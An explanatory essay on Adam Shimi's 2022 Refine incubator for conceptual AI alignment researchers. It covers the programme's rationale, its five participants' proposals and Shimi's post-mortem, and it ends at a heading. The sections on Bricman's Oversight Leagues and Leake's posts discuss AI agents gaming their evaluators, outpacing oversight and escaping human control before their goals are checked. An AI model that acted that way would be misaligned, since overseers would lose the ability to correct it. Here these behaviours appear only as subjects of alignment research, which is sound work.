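# The Refine incubator of 2022: what its one cohort produced and why Adam Shimi closed it

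## What Refine was meant to do and how it was set up

Refine was a three-month paid programme for people who wanted to become conceptual researchers in AI alignment. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture, a London company, from August to October 2022, with five participants. He had explained the thinking behind it in July in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). In November, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its stated aim and said he planned no further cohort.

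AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want, including systems that may become far more capable than any person. Researchers worry that a very capable system with the wrong goals could do damage that nobody could stop or reverse.

Conceptual alignment research tries to state the alignment problem clearly, clarify its main concepts and propose solutions. The rest of the field is mostly experimental work, which Shimi said in the comments on *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* accounted for the vast majority of the field's recent growth. Conceptual research can concern AI that resembles today's machine learning. Paul Christiano coined the term "prosaic alignment" for aligning such systems, and Shimi counted most of Christiano's work as conceptual.

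A research agenda is a set of questions and methods that someone pursues for years. Christiano's group had one on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a trained model to report what it has learned about the world, even when a human checker could not tell a true report from a plausible false one. John Wentworth had another on the hypothesis that very different minds, human or artificial, will develop many of the same basic concepts. A research bet is an idea worth trying for some months to see whether it might become an agenda.

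Shimi wanted more people like Christiano and Wentworth. In November, he described the aim as producing conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas". The plan he had published in April set a more modest goal for the three months. Each participant was to finish with one bet that deserved funding and could fill the following six months.

Shimi had been an independent alignment researcher before he joined Conjecture, where he led a team on epistemology, the study of how people come to know things. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the new company as a for-profit business. It announced its launch on 8 April 2022, with venture capital from Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Sam Bankman-Fried and others (Conjecture, 2022). Its research ranged from interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network) to the history and philosophy of alignment,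 and the announcement already included an incubator for new conceptual researchers. Refine participants did not have to work on Conjecture's agendas or Shimi's own ideas, or collaborate with anyone at the company afterwards.

### The argument for more variety

Shimi started from the view that no existing approach to alignment looked like a full solution. In Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, from April 2022, he gave a doubt and a benefit for each of seven approaches. He disagreed with how Christiano's group had stated its problem and with every proposed solution, but he thought the attempt had pushed many people either to solve the problem or to explain why they couldn't. He was unsure whether Wentworth's hypothesis was true, but it gave researchers a new way to think about the old worry that a small error in specifying human values could lose most of what matters. He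 called such proposals productive mistakes because they fail as solutions but still reveal something that others can build on. The phrase goes back to the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction".

Shimi also argued from history that hard discoveries have tended to come from many partial and conflicting approaches, which someone later combines. His most detailed case, from the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of chemistry, appears in *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?*, which Shimi published a week after the main post. Early in the nineteenth century, chemists passed an electric current through water and got hydrogen at one wire and oxygen at the other. If the current was splitting water molecules, the two gases should have appeared in the same place, but they appeared inches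 apart. Ritter concluded that water was an element, and that each kind of electricity combined with it to make a different gas. Chemists who still held water to be a compound proposed that the current might have left an imbalance of ingredients around each wire, carried one ingredient invisibly across, or set off a chain of exchanges between neighboring molecules all the way from one wire to the other.

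Nobody won that argument, and electrochemists kept using several systems at once. Decades later, Arrhenius built the theory of ions from parts of three of them. Berzelius supplied the charged ions, Faraday had weakened the hold of purely electrostatic reasoning, and Clausius contributed the idea that molecules split spontaneously as they move. Chang claims that Arrhenius could not have reached the theory this way if electrochemists had used only one system.

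Shimi attributed the pattern to diminishing returns. A researcher with one way of looking at a problem gets less and less new evidence out of it, so Shimi thought it was a mistake to ask which alignment researcher the field should want ten copies of. He also expected alignment to be unusually hard, for reasons he listed in Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*. Researchers cannot examine the systems they worry about, because nobody has built one. Waiting until somebody does would not solve this, since the first serious failure may not allow a second try. Alignment research therefore lacks both direct observation and trial and error, two of the ordinary supports of science. Shimi concluded from all this that the field needed many more people, working on the problem from many more angles.

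The history supports a weaker claim than that. Shimi's own examples include successes with a single approach, namely Newtonian mechanics and the comparative method linguists use to reconstruct dead parent languages. He argued that variety helps when the evidence is scattered, so he had to assume that this is true of alignment. The electrolysis puzzle also took most of a century to resolve, while Shimi thought the field might have 5 to 15 years. He conceded that science had historically been too slow to meet that deadline, and hoped researchers could speed it up by studying what had slowed it down and removing it, but the chemists' history doesn't support that hope.

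The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) warns that general commitments to plurality in science mean very little until somebody specifies them. Shimi specified that he wanted different approaches to the alignment problem and different ways of making it concrete. He was wary of letting people vary the problem itself, because they would drift towards easier ones. A commenter on *Productive Mistakes* agreed with the goal but raised two worries about pursuing it directly. The first was that pushing people towards variety might lead them to give up on principled thinking too early and produce wacky proposals. The second was that the odd-looking ideas people remember from history only had to solve some important problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve this particular one. Both worries applied to Refine, since it set out to select and train for unusual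 thinking.

### From obstacles to a programme

Shimi thought the field had so few conceptual researchers with approaches of their own because of how people entered it. Nearly every route involved mentorship by an established conceptual researcher, and newcomers who learned the field this way also absorbed their mentor's assumptions about what the problem consists of. Shimi called these assumptions ontological commitments, and thought they made it hard even to see very different approaches.

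Shimi's remedy was a generalist mentor who could find value and faults in almost any approach and who would not supervise work on the mentor's own agenda. In 2022 he was the only such mentor. He thought this would also take up less time from established researchers, who were scarce.

This was the main difference Shimi saw between Refine and other programmes. SERI MATS (now MATS) paired newcomers with established researchers, and in Shimi's view it produced more people for existing agendas, a model he called the "accelerated PhD". He put the latest edition of AI Safety Camp, which he had helped with, in the same category; earlier editions had lacked detailed feedback from generalists. PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences, aimed for diversity but not necessarily to create new conceptual researchers. Shimi thought its fellows might be good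 candidates for later cohorts of Refine. AGI Safety Fundamentals was a course that didn't ask participants to do research, and he found it strongly influenced by the commitments of one researcher, Richard Ngo.

A second obstacle was the belief, shared by candidates and organisers, that a conceptual researcher had to know the whole alignment literature, master mathematics and philosophy, and have a background in machine learning. Shimi rejected all three requirements. He thought the literature was broad but shallow, so knowing a few key ideas mattered more than covering all of it. He also thought that a lot of good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy, and that people could learn the machine learning they needed or work on approaches that depended on it less.

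Refine selected applicants first for being "relentlessly resourceful", then for access to strange ideas and ways of framing things, and only then for their understanding of alignment. The first phrase comes from the essayist and startup investor Paul Graham, who used it to mean the opposite of hapless. Graham argued that founders need more than determination, because the difficulties in any interesting field are new and founders have to keep changing their plans. Adam Shimi also modelled Refine on startup incubators such as Y Combinator. In a question-and-answer session in April, he said that experience in alignment might help an applicant, but could be a problem if it brought commitments strong enough to limit exploration.

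When Shimi opened applications in April, one reader doubted that he would find such people. The reader argued that the intelligence and drive he wanted are both rare and largely fixed early in life, and that most people who have them are already on profitable paths by the time they leave university. The reader advised him to recruit young people who were already remarkably successful. Refine's stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing, was enough to live on for three months but unlikely to draw anyone out of a lucrative career. Also in April, Conjecture advertised its ordinary research and engineering jobs at pay competitive with the largest technology companies.

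The last obstacle was that someone starting alone got almost no feedback. Even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum, the website where most of this work appears. Researchers usually asked people they knew instead, but newcomers had no such contacts. Refine therefore spent most of its time on criticism of participants' ideas.

In April Shimi planned to spend the first month discussing the problem and existing approaches, and about two months producing and testing bets. By July he had cut the first part to two weeks and extended the second to ten. Before both parts, there was a reading group on posts by Christiano, Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Andrew Critch and Nate Soares, who see the problem quite differently from one another. The first week covered the history and philosophy of science: productive mistakes, epistemological vigilance, pluralism, and a contrast that *Mosaic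 and Palimpsests* (Shimi, 2022) takes from the economist David Galenson, between artists who begin with a clear idea of their goal and artists whose best work comes last. The second week covered the epistemology of alignment, with a map of existing conceptual research and Shimi's own abstract statement of the problem, "unbounded atomic optimization". By this he meant a system that reshapes the world in steps nobody can interrupt and to a degree nobody can limit.

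Nearly everything in those two weeks was Shimi's own thinking. He intended it to point participants to the core questions while leaving them plenty of room. A general account of why alignment is hard constrains a newcomer less than an apprenticeship on one agenda, but it is still a set of ontological commitments, and all five participants got it from the same person.

Participants then worked in a loop. A participant proposed an idea, explored it, and discussed with a mentor what it assumed, where it failed, and what was interesting about it even if it was wrong. The idea was closed if it was irrelevant or not a priority, or if neither of them could see how to improve or extend it. The participant still wrote up a closed idea before starting on a new one. If the idea was still open, the participant repeated the process with the questions the discussion had raised.

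A newcomer who was not in the programme left an idea in the comments on *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, and Shimi's reply gives some sense of how one round of the loop might go. The idea was to penalise an AI for acquiring more computing power than it started with, since many frightening scenarios begin that way. Shimi first asked how anyone could limit the computing power of something much smarter than they are. Even if they could, too small an allowance would make the system uncompetitive, and other people would build one without the limit, while too large an allowance would no longer guarantee safety. If a right amount exists for each task, someone has to do the work of finding it. In Refine, the two might have ended there, with a post on why such limits fail against a clever enough system. Or they might have made the last difficulty the new topic, and the participant would have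 spent the next few days on how to calculate a safe allowance for a given task.

### Money, people and judges

The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks to humanity's long-run future, paid for the cohort, and Conjecture handled the operations. The April plan was to hold the whole programme in London. For administrative reasons, it began in France and later moved to Conjecture's London offices, which let Shimi keep it in person throughout.

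The participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia, and Shimi remarked that none was British or American. Without naming them, he described two as already having deep contact with the alignment field, two as having thought about the problem a good deal on their own, and one as fairly new to it. The group was fairly experienced for a programme that treated prior exposure as a possible handicap.

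Shimi worried about how constant assessment affects people trying out risky ideas, so he decided to judge participants only at selection and in the post-mortem, and in between to think only about how to help them. At the end, participants would produce a final write-up and get help with grant applications or finding a job. Five outside researchers (Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth) had also agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. Shimi later named all of them except Kumar as examples of the kind of researcher he had hoped to create. They were well placed to recognise good conceptual work, but their excitement would not show whether the work was radically different, because established researchers may well be most excited by ideas close to their own.

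If Refine produced exciting research and researchers, Conjecture would prioritise repeating, improving and expanding it, perhaps in a decentralised form. If it did not, Shimi promised to learn as much as possible from the failure and try other ways of getting varied conceptual research.

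## What the participants wrote

Refine's participants published on LessWrong, a discussion forum closely linked to the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's page on the programme lists 26 posts by the five of them, dated from 13 August to 4 November 2022. The last, a guide for newcomers by Chin, came out after the programme had ended. Without it there are 25, and Shimi counted "around 25" that November.

| Participant | Posts | Posts for a blog post day | Total reading time (forum's estimate) |
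|---|---|---|---|
| Bricman | 9 | 3 | 91 minutes |
| Chin | 7 | 3 | 67 minutes |
| Leake | 6 | 4 | 29 minutes |
| Gietelink Oldenziel | 3 | 2 | 11 minutes |
| Linsefors | 1 | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Total | 26 | 13 | 203 minutes |

Some of the 26 posts are detailed proposals. The others include two on an existing course in machine learning safety, a summary of another researcher's proposal, and a list of posts that the author did not expect to write.

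### Three blog post days

Half of the posts came from three days that Shimi set aside for writing. He announced the results of the first day on 13 August, after the week of reading, discussion and exercises on epistemology. The five participants published six posts, two of them by Leake. The second day came a week later, after participants had spent their first week researching their own ideas. Only Bricman, Chin and Leake published, one post each. Shimi thought the day had still gone well, because the others had done interesting research or reading while they tried to write.

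Shimi gave participants from Monday to Friday for the third blog post day and announced the results on 17 September. In *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (2022), he explained that the programme was then mostly pushing people to generate and revise ideas. It put less weight on legibility, meaning how easily an outsider could follow an idea, which he planned to turn to in October. The third day was mainly meant to make participants seek feedback. Four participants published one post each, and the fifth was trying out a research support role. By elimination, the fifth was Linsefors, whose only post dates from the first day.

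Nineteen of the 26 posts predate October, so most of what participants published comes from before Shimi began to press them for clarity.

### Leake's Insulated Goal-Program

Leake's main proposal, from the first blog post day, responds to a standard worry about giving goals to a very intelligent AI. Any goal people write down will probably have flaws, and an AI much smarter than its designers will be good at finding outcomes that satisfy the written goal but that nobody wants.

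Leake proposed splitting the problem into two tasks. The first is to build a very intelligent AI whose only basic goal is to run one particular program. The second is to write that program, the goal-program, so that running it produces something valuable. The AI would have no reason to tamper with the program, because its goal is to run that exact program, and running altered versions would waste computing power. Leake therefore described the program as insulated from the AI's choices. The simplest way to insulate it is to make it fully deterministic.

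The insulation lets designers use parts they could not trust elsewhere. Suppose a neural network with a rough grasp of human values has to pick out good worlds from a set of simulated ones. If a superintelligent AI proposed the worlds in order to score well, it could find some that fool the network. Inside the goal-program, the AI gains nothing by fooling the network, so a rough grasp might be good enough. The program could also contain simulated researchers with as much time as they needed to work out alignment.

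The proposal gives up the physical world. An AI whose only goal is to run a program has reason to turn everything, including Earth, into computing hardware. Leake expected and accepted this, hoping that people, or at least their values, would survive inside the program. This outcome would also solve a problem with more restrained AIs, which might do no harm themselves but leave some careless company free to build a dangerous AI six months later. Leake's AI would leave nobody able to build one. Ideally, Leake wanted the program to receive the state of the world from before the AI changed it, and thought that quantum computing might make it possible to simulate Earth again.

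Leake's companion post, *goal-program bricks* (2022), listed possible components, including uploaded human minds ("ems"), neural networks with a rough version of human values or skills ("elves"), a copy of the internet, and searches through the space of possible programs for worlds worth keeping. In one plan, the elves use the copy of the internet to reconstruct human minds, which then solve alignment. Leake warned that a search through programs could also turn up harmful ones, but liked that engineers could test many of the components separately. A reader replied that only a person can judge how well a situation satisfies their own values. The reader worried that many alignment proposals implicitly assume that someone will decide for everyone else, and was unsure whether Leake's did.

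Another reader pointed out that Leake's main idea already had a name, indirect normativity, coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* (2022) defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano, one of the researchers Shimi held up as a model, had worked on a version of the idea ten years before Leake. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he offered what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it was an adequate solution.

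The reader who supplied the name had once favoured much the same version, and gave several reasons for abandoning it:

- Nobody knows how to write the goal-program. The most straightforward way is to use an uploaded human mind, and very capable AI will probably arrive before anyone can make one.
- If people did have a good imitation of a human, they could use it to build a system that consults many copies of that imitation. This could help them judge a wider range of outcomes reliably, and they could get an aligned AI without destroying the physical world.
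- Nobody knows how to build an AI that wants to run a given program, or that would adopt the goals the program eventually produced.
- Humanity may not have a final set of goals for the program to find, since reflection on values need not ever finish. The reader expected a series of improving approximations instead, which would be safe only for an AI that pursued its goals mildly. Leake's AI would do the opposite.

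Someone else answered the third point with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which an agent's goals are already about which programs should run. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes agents that form hypotheses about the physical world and the results of computations together. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is carrying out, so the goal "make sure this program runs" can be stated exactly. The respondent said only that this showed how to build such an AI "to a 0th approximation", and also raised a new worry, that the inhabitants of a simulated utopia might build a dangerous AI of their own.

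About a year after *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* appeared, one of its co-authors wrote that the strongest objection to the theory was an apparent conflict between its "monotonicity principle" and human preferences. Roughly, the principle means that an agent cannot prefer that a computation not run, but people do want some things not to happen. Leake's AI avoids this conflict because its only goal is to have a computation run. However, the theory addresses only one of the reader's objections, and it does not supply the missing goal-program.

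### Bricman's Oversight Leagues

Bricman published Oversight Leagues on 9 September, between the second and third blog post days. The proposal concerns an AI agent and an evaluator, a second system that scores the agent's behavior. An agent "games" its evaluator when it earns high scores without doing what people wanted. Bricman started from five assumptions:

1. People will probably not be able to write down human values exactly before they deploy transformative AI, so they will have to rely on an imperfect evaluator.
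2. An agent above a certain level of capability can game any fixed evaluator, and an agent that improves faster than its evaluator will eventually overtake it.
3. Humans cannot do the evaluating themselves, because they cannot improve fast enough.
4. An agent can still learn from an evaluator that is slightly ahead of it.
5. Even a small lead for the agent would be catastrophic, because the agent could use it to secure its position for good.

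The evaluator therefore has to keep improving at least as fast as the agent, without depending on human effort. Bricman's solution was to have each train against the other. Each faces the other's latest version and a mixture of older ones, so that it does not forget weaknesses it has already found. During training, the evaluator also simulates how the agent would respond over the next few steps to a change in the evaluator, and avoids changes that the agent could easily counter.

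The evaluator gets two further kinds of training to help it stay ahead. One uses inputs with tiny alterations chosen to cause the largest possible error, a standard way to make neural networks more robust. The other, which Bricman called contrastive dreaming, allows large alterations and searches for the input the evaluator would rate most highly. The evaluator then learns to treat that input as a bad example. Bricman compared this with DeepDream, which can alter a picture to make an image classifier as confident as possible that it shows a dog. The result looks nothing like a real dog, so it reveals errors in what the classifier has learned about dogs.

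One reader challenged the second assumption, which treats capability as a single scale. In the reader's example, an agent can game a very strong evaluator but not a weak one that almost any other agent can game, because the weak evaluator is built to detect this agent's source code. No single ranking can describe all three. Bricman agreed that this was probably the most fragile assumption, but wondered whether the training process could ever produce such an evaluator. The example is contrived, but it points to a real difficulty. Bricman's own post noted that it would be hard to keep the evaluator ahead everywhere if it and the agent had different strengths.

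Shimi's objection was more serious. He pointed out that the process could settle on many different end points, all consistent with the examples people gave it at the start, and that Bricman had no argument that it would reach one they wanted. For example, if every example of good behavior shows a person who is well off and also looks pleased, an evaluator could learn to reward either. If it learned to reward looking pleased, it would be wrong even if it always stayed ahead of its agent.

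The evaluator in Bricman's proposal learns about human values from a fixed set of good examples and a growing supply of increasingly subtle bad ones from the agent. It never consults people again, which Bricman conceded was a shortcoming. Bricman looked for evidence in generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes, for example of images, while another learns to tell them from real ones. The fakes get much closer to real images than random noise does, which suggests that competition can lead a system towards something nobody has defined. But they still contain errors, and Bricman was unsure whether competition would take an evaluator all the way to human values.

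### The rest of the posts

Oversight Leagues was the first of seven posts in a series, all published within five weeks. In *Hypothesis Subspace*, Bricman called the series a "living collection" of alignment proposals. The second proposal, ideological inference engines, used an inference procedure to build up a body of knowledge about human preferences. By the third, Bricman had seen a weakness in the first two. People no longer had to specify the right values in advance, but they still had to specify the right procedure for finding them.

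That third proposal, representational tethers, tried to make an AI's concepts more like human ones. During training, one translator would turn the model's internal state into something human, such as a pattern of brain activity or a passage of text, and a second would turn it back. Training would reward the model when the round trip kept the meaning and when the human version looked natural. These two aims conflict, because a translator could encode everything perfectly in binary, using two brain states as 0 and 1, but the result would look nothing like human thought. Bricman considered written text the most realistic choice, since people could then read what the model was thinking. But one second of the model's processing might take an hour to read, and the translators might learn to use ordinary words as a private code, for instance by swapping "red" and "blue" in both directions. Bricman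 presented the method as one convenient part of a solution, because somebody would still have to specify the model's main goal.

Leake's post for the second day explained a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The AI would work out who its user was and then help that person. To do so it needs a mathematical test of what counts as an agent with goals. For an agent G and a possible goal U, Kosoy's measure is

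g(G|U) = −log Pr[a random policy does at least as well at U as G does].

If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as G, the measure is 10 bits. Kosoy then subtracts K(U), the length of the shortest program that can describe the goal. Without that penalty, a table would count as an excellent agent for the goal of being exactly that table. The AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing, picks its likely user among them, and pursues the goals that user had before the AI existed, so it has no reason to change what the user wants.

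A reader wondered whether the penalty was strong enough. Almost no random policy would exactly match a particular person's behavior over a long enough series of actions, so the best-scoring goal might be "do exactly what this brain would do", no matter how long the description of the brain was. The reader was not sure this was plausible.

On the third day, Leake asked in what order a rapidly improving AI would gain various abilities. If it could work out what PreDCA required long before it could escape human control, people could check the goal and correct it. If it could escape first, they would have to get the goal right without a test. Leake expected that an escaped AI would soon be able to destroy the world. Two more posts followed in October. One of them, an overview of Leake's outlook on AI risk, got 63 points from readers' votes, the most of any participant's post.

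Chin had worked as an engineer in oil and gas and had known about alignment for a year or two, but admitted on the first day to having missed the main point. Safety engineers list specific failures, estimate how likely each is and guard against them, and Chin had approached AI the same way. Killing everyone seemed a tiny part of all the things a powerful AI might do, so Chin thought it would take extremely bad luck. Conversations at Refine changed Chin's mind. It helped to picture the AI as an immensely powerful person who pursues its goals with no real understanding of what humans are, and removes them once they get in the way. Chin concluded that the hard part was giving an AI something like the human understanding of people, but remained highly uncertain about this.

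Readers suggested other candidates for the main point. One argued that an AI that tries to maximise any approximation of human values will cause a catastrophe, so looking for the right values to give it doesn't help. Another thought that competition between AIs would favour those that cared most about gaining resources and least about people. A week later, Chin, who had blamed an engineering background for the original confusion, asked what would happen if people approached AI safety as a technical engineering problem. On 31 October, Chin published the longest post by any participant, on building safety into the development of machine learning systems.

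Gietelink Oldenziel's first post, *All the posts I will never write*, was Shimi's idea. It sketched more than two dozen possible posts, many of them about probability, mathematics or biology. One asked how much complexity evolution can create in a given time. Another compared some problems to squishy gel toys, because direct attempts seem to make progress but only move the difficulty elsewhere. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that alignment might be one of these problems. In October he reported that he had managed to write more by writing short notes instead of full posts, lowering his expectations, letting drafts sit and working with other people. Being in Conjecture's London office among people interested in alignment had also helped, because at home he was the only one.

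Linsefors's single post, *How I think about alignment*, got 11 comments, more than any other participant's.

### How new the ideas were

Bricman was the most open about borrowing ideas. Training against present and past opponents came from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II, and the look-ahead came from work on generative adversarial networks. Bricman compared this borrowing with an earlier alignment proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, which had adapted the training method of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Bricman believed contrastive dreaming was the only new ingredient. Bricman also acknowledged that representational tethers resembled half a dozen other proposals, including a recent one by Eric Drexler. Unlike one of them, the Visible Thoughts Project, tethers did not need specially written examples of a character's thoughts.

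In Leake's case, a reader pointed out the precedent. Another reader had thought of something similar but had posted it only in a group for effective altruism memes. A third found that the post exposed a blind spot. This reader had often wondered what virtual world to live in, but had never thought of separating that world's program from the machine that runs it.

Shimi's case for variety left room for ideas built from existing ones, as Arrhenius had built his theory of ions from parts of older systems. Participants' interest in Kosoy's work fits less easily with Shimi's view that mentorship draws newcomers into existing approaches, because Kosoy was not mentoring Leake or Gietelink Oldenziel on her own agenda. Leake, who had worked from a recorded talk, explained Kosoy's PreDCA in one post and used it as the main example in another. Gietelink Oldenziel's list of unwritten posts included a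 "book club" with entries on possible flaws in PreDCA, such as an intelligent agent spread out so widely that the AI fails to notice it.

Chin's engineering approach was closer to what Shimi had hoped outsiders would bring, although the methods were familiar in other industries. Gietelink Oldenziel's list ranged more widely than anything else the group published, but most entries were a few lines long, too short for a reader to judge which would have withstood scrutiny.

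## Shimi's case that the programme failed and should not be repeated

Conjecture published Shimi's *What I Learned Running Refine* on 24 November 2022, a few weeks after the cohort finished. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, and one was still developing one. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (bringing people, money or institutions into a field instead of doing its research). The last felt they needed more skills before working directly on alignment. None had a research agenda radically different from established approaches, so Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5.

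The score gives no partial credit, so a participant with a promising but fairly conventional bet counts the same as one who isn't ready to start. Two of the five might have met the more modest April goal of one fundable bet per participant, though Shimi did not say whether anyone had funded them.

Shimi was still happy with much of what had happened. Several alignment researchers had told him that participants understood the problem deeply by the end. All five had become more productive, some at writing and others at iterating on ideas, and all had met many researchers and fellow newcomers. He found some of their posts exciting and had learned a lot about management. In a leaving survey, every participant said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most of them, possibly all, to make relevant contributions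 to the field.

In a footnote, he added that some participants had already been working in alignment, so part of their understanding may predate Refine. He had also received negative feedback from alignment researchers, but gave more weight to the praise because the field is so negative by default. Praise from people who rarely give it is some evidence, but he didn't report how many comments of each kind he had received or what the critics disliked, so readers cannot weigh them. The survey is weak evidence too, since five people were rating a programme that had just paid and housed them.

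A day earlier, in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture had judged Refine a better field-building effort than research effort. Most participants had said the main benefit was immersion in the field and a better grasp of the hard parts of alignment.

### Three failures of execution

Shimi blamed the result on a "lack of optimization". He thought he had not pushed hard enough for radically different agendas at any stage, starting with recruitment. He had advertised only on websites and in chat groups used by effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and by rationalists, the community around LessWrong. The applicants had a lot in common as a result, and he saw no way he could have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist. Finding one would have taken targeted outreach, and even that might have failed. PIBBSS brought together a more varied group,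 but it still had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

Shimi also thought he should have selected much harder for people who:

- want to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible
- can tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of independent research
- can generate their own ideas
- can make mistakes and change their minds.

Most participants did well on these traits overall, but each needed to improve on at least one. None of the four concerns how unusual a person's ideas are. Selecting more strictly for them might produce people who could work alone straight after the programme, but they could all work on familiar things. Of Shimi's proposed corrections, only wider recruitment is aimed directly at getting radically different ideas.

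Finally, Shimi criticised the teaching. He wished he had done more, earlier, to help participants build a gears-level model of alignment, meaning a detailed understanding of how each part of the problem affects the others. Apart from feedback on ideas, the programme had mostly consisted of discussing two of his own, epistemological vigilance and unbounded atomic optimization.

### What Shimi had taught

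Epistemological vigilance is the habit of exposing and questioning hidden assumptions. The term comes from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard, and Pierre Bourdieu and two colleagues applied it to sociology. A sociologist who lacks it might, for example, ask children to sort their games into three categories chosen in advance, then treat the sorted games as evidence that the categories are right.

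In Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi listed six assumptions that serve ordinary science and engineering well but that alignment researchers cannot take for granted. Two of them, that researchers can examine the thing they study and can safely try again after a failure, had already figured in his argument for variety. The other four are:

- **Boundedness.** An engineer designing a bridge can estimate the greatest force it will have to withstand. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a future AI could change the world, except for the very loose limits set by physics.
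- **Relaxed ergodicity.** Physicists can often predict how a gas will behave by averaging over the states it could be in now. A powerful AI would steer the world towards outcomes that are otherwise very unlikely, so averages over present possibilities would mislead.
- **Closedness.** Scientists usually isolate what they study, but this can hide the problem. Some attacks on computer systems exploit details such as a processor's power consumption, which formal descriptions of the system generally leave out.
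- **Newtonian reactions.** A push on a simple object has a predictable effect. A treatment that blocks some of a cancer's signalling pathways may instead lead it to adapt and use the others, and an AI might also find another route to its goal when people close one off.

The failures compound each other. If nobody can bound the damage from a first attempt, researchers can't safely learn by trial and error, so they have to start before there is anything to examine. Shimi wanted researchers to notice when they were relying on one of the six assumptions and be ready to defend it, but he did not require them to agree that all six fail. He hoped the list would help newcomers, though he warned even then that it was far from enough to teach them to avoid the field's traps.

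Shimi used the term "unbounded atomic optimization" to try to describe what competing stories about AI risk have in common, which is the reshaping of the world without any known limit or practical way to interrupt it. He borrowed "atomic" from distributed computing, where no other process can observe an atomic operation half finished. An AI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond, or stopping it might require more cooperation between companies and governments than they can manage. Someone who finds the first story far-fetched therefore still has to deal with the second.

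One of his examples is an order for 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice what was produced at the time. A system could meet it without doing anything drastic. But if the system must also ensure that production never falls short, it can always use more power to make success slightly more certain. It might eventually rebuild the Earth around making paperclips and leave no humans who could interfere.

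Both ideas help explain why alignment might be hard, but neither tells a newcomer much about what other researchers have tried. Shimi now thought that participants should have started with a broad survey of the state of the art and tried to poke as many holes as possible in models of alignment. He also wanted more explicit exercises, such as building a "treeory of change", apparently a tree-shaped version of a theory of change, which explains how a piece of work is supposed to lead to its intended result. He believed that all five participants had acquired a deep model by the end, but that they would have got far more out of their mentoring if they had started with one. Mentors had put a lot of effort into translating participants' ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

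This remedy partly reverses Shimi's own decision to shorten the opening part of the programme. He also did not discuss the risk that an early tour of existing work, even with a generalist as guide, could lead newcomers to absorb the field's assumptions along with its knowledge. He had founded Refine because of that worry.

### The doubt about the target

Shimi then questioned whether Refine should have tried to create researchers with radically different agendas at all. He had become suspicious of goals this "instrumental", meaning goals that matter only because they might help achieve something else.

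Shimi thought the main difficulty was working out what concretely has to be done to solve alignment, and what sort of person is best suited to do it. Training researchers to look for new directions leaves both questions to the next generation. He accepted that this could be right if there were plenty of time, because the benefits would compound. Even with little time, he thought it might be the best choice for someone with no ideas of their own.

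However, Shimi believed that there was little time and that he had a plan. His epistemology team at Conjecture was working on why alignment is hard and how to deal with those difficulties, and he thought hardly anyone else was taking that approach. He also considered himself worse at field-building than almost every field-builder he knew, and thought all he really added was his own unusual ideas, which he could share without running a programme. On this view, even a successful second cohort could have been a poor use of his time.

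The argument depends heavily on the quality of his plan, which *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022) had described two months earlier. The team was then Shimi, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. They had interviewed alignment researchers, including Wentworth, Kosoy, Hubinger, Byrnes and Refine's participants, about what slowed them down. The most common answer was running experiments, followed by formalising intuitions, combining scattered insights and proving theorems.

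The team responded that none of these is strictly necessary for producing knowledge. Einstein arrived at relativity by working from known laws of physics, without new experiments, and Faraday found the main principles of electromagnetism without formalising them. The team suspected that researchers had absorbed habits about how research ought to proceed and no longer noticed them. It proposed uncovering these habits in conversation, as a therapist might, and offering alternatives from the history of science.

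Linda Linsefors, one of Refine's participants, questioned the examples in a exchange recorded in *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*, the Alignment Forum's record of his comments. She thought it was obvious that a scientist need not do all four things, and that the examples did not show that a scientist could do without all four. Shimi answered that the activities are often valuable, but that people easily start treating them as compulsory.

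A more basic problem with the case against Refine is that methodological therapy was instrumental too. It was meant to make other people's research faster, and those researchers would still have had to find out what solves alignment. It might have worked sooner than training newcomers, since its first clients were already established, but Shimi conceded that the team had so far failed to make its route to impact clear, even to itself. The weakest step in that route was from better theories of knowledge to quick improvements in alignment research.

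Conjecture was no more encouraging. It credited the team with taking on philosophical questions that few others were asking, but concluded that the team's work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". The retrospective's central comparison was between Shimi's plan and another cohort. Shimi thought it favoured his plan, though there was little evidence yet that the plan worked.

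Short timelines alone cannot explain the change of mind either. In September Shimi was still writing of a timeline of 5 to 15 years, and he had started Refine with a similar deadline in mind. He had changed how he compared the programme with other uses of his time.

### Whether the argument supports closing

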